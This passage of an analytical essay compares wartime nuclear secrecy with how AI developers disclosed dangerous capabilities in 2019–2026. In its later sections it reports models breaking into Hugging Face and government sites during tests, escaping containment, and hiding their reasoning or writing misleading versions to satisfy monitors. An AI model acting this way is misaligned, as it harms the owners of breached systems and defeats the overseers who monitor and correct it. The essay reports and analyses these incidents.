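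### American physicists censor themselves

After Joliot refused, Szilard wrote to him in July 1939 that the really dangerous questions hadn't come up yet, and that a "second line of defense" might still be possible. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He also suggested paying young physicists to withhold their work, since they had reputations to make and would lose the most by staying silent.

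That spring Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, the group's senior physicist, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also misled British scientists, who thought carbon an unlikely choice.

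In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to delay a paper that suggested a route to plutonium, which would later fuel the Nagasaki bomb. But an agreement to withhold research restrains only people who recognise the danger, and in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, solved this by asking journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee circulated sensitive papers to a few researchers and expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit. Within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published about fission, without government help.

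Breit's plan had advantages over the 1939 pact. It covered only one country, editors could enforce it, and nobody had to trust a competitor to stay silent. It also began as the French army was collapsing. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Soviet armed forces, tried to persuade his colleagues to revive nuclear research but failed. He then noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear physics. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to call for a Soviet one.

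Flerov interpreted the silence as an audience should under the theory of unraveling. He knew that American physicists had been making rapid progress, so he could rule out that they had nothing to report. Breit's committee had kept the results secret, but the silence itself revealed that they were worth hiding.

German scientists seem not to have drawn the same conclusion. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) quotes the physicist Walther Gerlach, whom British intelligence secretly recorded in August 1945 saying that he had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy work on uranium. He also admitted to hiding the names of his informants from interrogators, so he may not have been frank about the rest. If he was, the Germans learned nothing from the same silence that another rival had learned a great deal from.

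It isn't clear how much Flerov's letter achieved, because Stalin already had other sources. The physicist Maslov had urged the defence commissar to pursue atomic weapons in February 1941, and the British report had reached Moscow that October. Holloway attributes the order Stalin signed on September 28, 1942, to new information about German work and to the advice of a senior physicist. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* gives the popular version, in which Flerov alerts Stalin and then returns from the front to work on the project. Flerov's inference was sound, but his letter was probably one of several warnings that together became convincing.

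### The German project and Heisenberg's silence

The German programme that had caused such fear was small. Holloway cites an estimate that it employed about 1,000 people in all. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg how much money he needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. *Atom-Smashing Experiment at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin (1939)*, from German History in Documents and Images, adds that the regime expected a quick victory and never made nuclear research a priority.

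Historians disagree about why Heisenberg asked for so little. Thomas Powers argues that he knew how to make a bomb and hid this from his government. If so, his decision to stay silent was the most important one of its kind in this history. Others think he never worked out how little uranium a bomb needs. It counts against Powers that Heisenberg at first refused to believe the Hiroshima bomb was atomic, and that his estimates of the uranium needed were confused. Holloway describes an intermediate view, that Heisenberg wasn't eager to build a bomb and so never made the effort to find out.

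A few writers think Germany got further than this. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2024) argues that Alsos, the American-led mission that searched Germany for evidence of nuclear work, failed to investigate some sites and scientists properly, and that any more advanced findings may still be secret. The secrecy argument could explain away any lack of evidence. According to public accounts, the mission found an unfinished reactor, some papers on basic physics and little else.

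The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, was apparently convinced by late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme. But another member, Gerard Kuiper, still worried in March 1945 that Germany might have a decisive weapon ready in time, according to a letter reproduced in the 2025 version of the Rider Institute's book. The Allies could settle the question only by sending people into German laboratories, which they couldn't do until their armies got there.

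Physicists had justified the American project as a response to a possible German bomb, but it continued after that reason disappeared. By then the government had spent several years and a great deal of money on the work and was still at war with Japan. In August 1945 it used the bomb against Japan, which had no prospect of building one.

### Bohr's proposal

In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He hoped that the two sides would see the bomb as a common threat and agree to control it together. The two leaders rejected his proposal in September.

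Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the atomic bomb project while American and British leaders still thought it was secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory, later gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have given away almost nothing. A government that doesn't know about a leak will overestimate how much it would lose by disclosing.

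An American advisory committee recommended in 1945 that President Truman tell Stalin about the bomb. At Potsdam that July, Truman mentioned to him only a weapon of unusual destructive power. Witnesses disagree about whether Stalin thanked him, said he hoped Truman would use it against Japan, or just nodded.

Holloway sympathized with Bohr when he began his research, but finished it unconvinced. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him, and might have taken the news as a threat. He still believes a frank statement at Potsdam would have been better, because it might have reduced the mistrust that followed.

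Stalin seems to have responded less to reports of a capability than to a demonstration of it. Despite years of intelligence, the Soviet project had only about 1,000 people in early 1945, and in May its leaders were asking for just 400 more at the main laboratory. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the change to August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin made the bomb a top priority. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. Hiroshima wasn't the only reason for this growth, because the end of the war had also freed workers and money.

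### How far the analogy holds

The physicists competed with one another, though less intensely than companies do. Joliot wanted funding, Harteck wanted support for research, and young Americans needed publications. Breit could protect most of what an author stood to lose from delaying publication by recording the date of the discovery. A developer that postpones a release loses revenue, which a dated record wouldn't replace. The failed pact of 1939 is therefore a better guide to voluntary silence among AI companies than the successful censorship of 1940.

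War also made that censorship acceptable to American physicists, who agreed to it only when Germany was conquering France. AI companies in peacetime have no comparable reason to submit their papers to a committee. But governments didn't need to be at war to take an interest in the bomb. Harteck and Groth wrote to the German army more than four months before the fighting started.

The most important difference between uranium and AI is that only a state had the money, factories and uranium to build an atomic bomb. A physicist who kept quiet in 1939 might therefore have prevented the weapon from existing. If a developer's model can already break into networks, keeping quiet can't prevent that capability from existing. The best argument for silence in 1939 is thus much weaker for AI, except when the developer has only an idea for a capability and hasn't built it.

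Theft is more dangerous with AI than it was with the bomb. The Soviet Union had a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but didn't test a copy until August 1949, because it first had to find uranium and produce plutonium. A state that stole a finished AI model could start using it as soon as it had enough chips.

Lead time is also worth more when a defence exists. Frisch and Peierls could propose little to protect the public beyond squads to measure radiation, so the British government mainly used their warning to start work on its own bomb. Officials who learn that an AI model can hack may also choose to race, but they can instead use the time to prepare defences, an option governments lacked in 1940.

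Other parts of the story apply to AI as well. A pact of silence in any field fails if one capable laboratory stays outside it. Rivals who know a field will notice when its leaders stop publishing, and they can watch AI companies more closely than Flerov could watch American physicists. A government may also continue a project after the fear behind it has proved false. A developer should therefore find out, before warning officials about a rival, what they would do if the rival turned out to have nothing.

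## How AI developers have disclosed in practice

Historians can date the physicists' warnings from letters and cables, but AI developers still have not published most of what they have known about their models or when they learned it. Public documents give at least partial dates for warnings about four models: OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

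Game theory suggests that a developer might warn early to gain an advantage, wait for a rival to warn, stay silent until somebody finds out, or disclose once others have. The table covers only warnings about capabilities, because incidents have tended to become public in different ways.

| Case | Developer knew | A government knew | Rivals and the public learned | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
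| **GPT-2** | By February 2019 | Date not known | February 2019 | Decision to withhold the model |
| **Claude Opus 4** | By May 2025 | Date not announced | May 22, 2025 | Release with stricter safeguards |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | By March 26, 2026 | By March 29, 2026 | March 26 (leak) and April 7 (announcement) | Leak, then a planned launch |
| **GPT-6 Astra, possibly Critical** | August 6, 2026 | Date not announced | August 7, 2026 | New test results |
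| **GPT-6 Astra, confirmed Critical** | By September 1, 2026 | Before release | September 1, 2026 | Approaching release |

Most of the gaps in the record concern disclosure to governments. Developers publish the date they told the public, but seldom the date they told officials, so it's hard to establish whether any of them told its home government first.

### GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its decision to withhold the full model at the same time, which is consistent with a warning made for a premium. With no commercial product to protect, the company gave up almost no revenue and got a great deal of attention, so even a small premium would have been enough to make the warning worthwhile. But OpenAI would have made the same announcement if it was sincerely worried about what people would do with the model.

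Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as a commercial product on May 22, 2025, under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, a stricter set of safeguards against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that, according to the company's modelling, someone might be able to use the model to synthesize something like COVID. Anthropic had tested how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, with biosecurity experts grading the results. Opus 4 helped significantly more than Google search or earlier models.

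Anthropic disclosed only that it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the new safeguards; it hadn't determined whether it was. Tests often can't establish more than this.

The announcement came on the day of the release, so it gave defenders no lead time. But when Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had already acknowledged that models in the near future might need stronger protection. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that required them. A general forecast like this lets officials start planning and gives rivals very little to copy.

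Anthropic could have been seeking a premium, since a reputation for caution helps sell models to large companies, but its own policy is at least as good an explanation. The policy requires the higher standard unless Anthropic can show that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. The new safeguards also blocked some legitimate questions, so customers would have wanted to know why. No law required any of this. TIME pointed out that Anthropic judges its own compliance and that the only likely penalty for breaking the policy is damage to its reputation.

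In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued similar warnings in the same week. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable at cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and acknowledged that the model's ability to find unknown flaws in working software could help attackers as well as defenders. Neither company waited for the other. Each gave its warning with a product launch, so release schedules explain the timing better than any calculation about who should warn first.

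### Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos case comes closest to a developer warning its government in confidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, the company spent 24 hours checking whether an early version was likely to damage its systems before staff began using it on February 24. Anthropic hadn't taken this precaution before. Testing then revealed the model's hacking ability.

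On March 26, a draft announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model turned up in a data store that the company had left public by mistake. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) reported that the draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Three days later, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic announced the model publicly on April 7.

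It isn't clear whether Anthropic told officials about its model before rivals learned of it. An Anthropic official told Nextgov that the company had briefed senior officials before "any external release" (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). The briefings covered attack and defence, and Anthropic also talked to CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. But the official gave no date for the briefings, and some outside customers were already trying the model when the draft leaked.

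Officials would have learned about Mythos 30 days before the leak if Anthropic briefed them on the day its staff began using it. If the briefing came in the three days after the leak, rivals and attackers who follow the news already knew.

The leaked draft is useful evidence about Anthropic's motive because the company wrote it before knowing it would leak. The draft already described a plan to give defenders early access and share the test results, so the leak didn't cause that plan, although it revealed the model to rivals 12 days early. This counts against the idea that Anthropic would have stayed silent until somebody detected the capability.

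A premium is more plausible, and critics often say that such warnings are marketing. Anthropic also had a reason to want officials' goodwill. MeriTalk reported that the company was in two legal disputes with the federal government during its discussions with officials, and the White House had ordered agencies to phase out its tools. The company could hope to improve its position by showing officials a model they might need. After the announcement, Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Nextgov that the government should make amends with Anthropic.

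But Anthropic had a good reason to warn even without a premium, because it expected others to develop the same capability. It wrote in its announcement, which Fortune (2026) quoted, that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that models anyone can download would catch up at finding flaws in about six months. Platformer's writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, added that the capability came from general improvements every lab was pursuing, not from special training in hacking. If so, other labs would soon have developed it even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

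Legal duty is a weaker explanation. California's law didn't require developers to promptly report a successful test, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that its own policy hadn't required it to withhold the model either.

Anthropic let some rivals use Mythos, as well as telling them that the capability existed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners for its early-access programme, including Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic had good reason to include Google, which has a browser and operating systems to protect. But by using Mythos, Google could also measure how far ahead Anthropic was, which it wouldn't have learned from a government briefing.

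Two unnamed sources told Axios that CISA didn't have Anthropic's Mythos model two weeks after its launch, although other agencies were using it (*CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic had told Platformer that it was available to help officials evaluate Mythos, but it was unclear whether they had accepted. CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, had apparently received the warning but not access to the model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, defenders gain most from using the better model themselves, so the warning was probably much less useful to CISA than access would have been.

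Anthropic later faced the kind of restriction that makes developers wary of governments when the Trump administration told it on June 12 to limit two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. Paganini (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, so it doesn't show that the government punished Anthropic for its warning in the spring. But another developer considering a confidential report would notice that the order applied to only one company's models.

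### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI told the public about Astra almost as soon as it had the results. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company explained that tests over the previous few days had led it to a conclusion the night before. It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

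- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model. It may have called officials before publishing, but the future tense suggests that most of the government's work with Astra had not yet begun. By publishing about four weeks before the model's release, OpenAI also let attackers and rivals know that the capability was probably achievable.

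The timing fits the pattern of a developer disclosing after others have. Anthropic had announced Mythos exactly four months earlier, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. After that, officials and journalists would have asked OpenAI what its next model could do, and silence would have looked suspicious. OpenAI may also have stood to gain from disclosing, because it could present itself as the first developer to identify a model this capable and the first to deal with it responsibly.

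The ordinary explanation is that OpenAI couldn't easily have kept the finding quiet. It had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and the employees affected would have wanted to know why. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company meant to release. Monitoring the models took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Giving up this time and computing power makes the warning harder to dismiss as cheap talk. But OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face attack as well as to Astra's results, so these measures don't show exactly how seriously it took those results.

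OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and gave much better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can check the claim themselves.

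AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3. The first warning therefore gave defenders 27 days and the confirmation gave them two, compared with the 12-week head start that *The Oracle's Gambit* recommends for a single flaw. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, which made the notice more useful than it would have been with a full release.

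The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI is a US company, but neither of its two statements on Astra's capability gives a date on which it briefed US officials.

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, according to CBS News. This looks like silence until detection, although companies routinely drop products without announcing it. OpenAI's reticence also makes the decision more credible, because a company that held back a model to look responsible would probably have announced it.

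### Break-ins during tests

Outsiders have often been the first to discover that an AI model has broken into somebody's systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face** | July 11–13, 2026 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| **Four developers' models breach systems in tests** | From April 2026, in Anthropic's case | From late July, with Google last |
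| **OpenAI models access US government websites** | Summer 2026 | Late September |

Four days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI had been silent until then because it didn't know of its involvement, so the case fits none of the strategic predictions well. The models escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, and some outside evaluators concluded that testing just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a badly behaved model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already".

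The second case is the closest to an experiment, because four developers received similar news at about the same time. In late July, Irregular told them that their models had breached real systems, but Constantin found that they disclosed this seven weeks apart. Anthropic was early, disclosing breaches of three organisations on July 30, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta followed, and Google disclosed only after a press report.

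This order fits the theory that each disclosure makes companies that remain silent look more suspicious. Google's delay also fits a strategy of staying silent until detected. But the companies may have needed different amounts of time to search their records and inform the organisations affected, and their contracts may have limited what they could say.

Chance alone could produce a gap this long. Suppose each company took three weeks on average to investigate and had the same chance of finishing each day, however long it had already taken. The gap between the first and last of the four to finish would average five and a half weeks, and would be seven weeks or more about a quarter of the time. Telling a slow investigation from a deliberate delay would require knowing when each company finished its investigation and when it told the victims.

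The same uncertainty arises in cases that affected governments. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, activity that the Associated Press dated to the summer. The Australian government also learned only in September about access in June to Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. A three-month delay looks bad if the developer noticed the access at once, but not if it noticed only in September.

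Developers announced most of the dangerous capabilities themselves, while victims, testers or journalists often made incidents public. The theory predicts this difference, because a capability impresses investors and an incident embarrasses the company. But the difference could arise even if developers reported everything as soon as they knew it, because they are the first to see their own test results and victims are often the first to notice a break-in.

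### Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 24, 2026, a warning came from employees. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

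All of this comes from unnamed sources. Mills had more than two dozen, but colleagues who have discussed the same few tests aren't independent witnesses. The most worried employees are also probably the most likely to talk to a journalist. The companies' replies support only part of the account. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

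The report fits a pattern in which companies stay silent until someone, in this case employees, detects the danger. Although the public lacked details about particular models, the companies hadn't hidden the general problem. Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and OpenAI's chief scientist had published his proposal for limits two days before Mills' article.

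Both companies had already revealed more flattering facts about their unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and OpenAI used another to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Investors heard about these achievements from the companies, but learned from anonymous employees that the models were difficult to control. A developer that cared more about investors than regulators would behave this way. An innocent explanation is that a proof is ready to publish once it is finished, while researchers may need months to understand why a model hides its reasoning.

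The article may have lowered Anthropic's share price. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cited a Yahoo Finance report that the company's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading that day, though news about Nvidia from the day before may have caused the fall. Such a fall gives a listed company a new reason to keep bad test results private. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. If the employees testified, Congress could ask which models they meant and what the tests had found.

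### Missing cases and uncertain motives

All this evidence leaves out the capabilities that developers have successfully concealed, and nobody knows how many there are. Outsiders can't estimate the number from the capabilities that become public without knowing how likely each was to come out. If three become public in a year and each had a 30 percent chance of coming out, developers were probably concealing about ten, and seven remain hidden. At a 10 percent chance, the total would be about 30, with 27 still hidden.

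Outside testers could find some of the missing cases, but they depend on the companies they examine. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one limited connection to the model with other testers, so they can't run large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

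The known cases are also few, and all the capability warnings in the table came from two companies. Each of the four models is included because its developer disclosed something, so these cases can show how developers disclose but not how often. Even in a random sample of four, developers that disclosed only half of their dangerous capabilities would have a one-in-16 chance of producing four disclosures.

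None of the cases clearly shows a developer waiting for a rival to warn first, the behavior that the volunteer's dilemma predicts. But a developer that waited successfully would look the same as one that had nothing to report. Google, Meta and xAI may have had no comparable finding before Anthropic announced Mythos, or they may have had one and been relieved when Anthropic spoke first.

Any account of a developer's motives for disclosing is a guess. A developer that wants influence and one that wants to protect hospitals might publish the same statement on the same day. Internal messages and the dates when companies briefed officials could help distinguish them. If a developer told its government weeks before it had anything to announce, and didn't mention this afterwards, publicity could hardly have been the reason.

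Even the public dates come largely from documents that companies publish when they launch a model. Mythos was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Without that card, the public might not know that staff began using Mythos on February 24. If developers start keeping their best models to themselves, as some of the employees in Mills' article want, they will have no launch to write a system card for.
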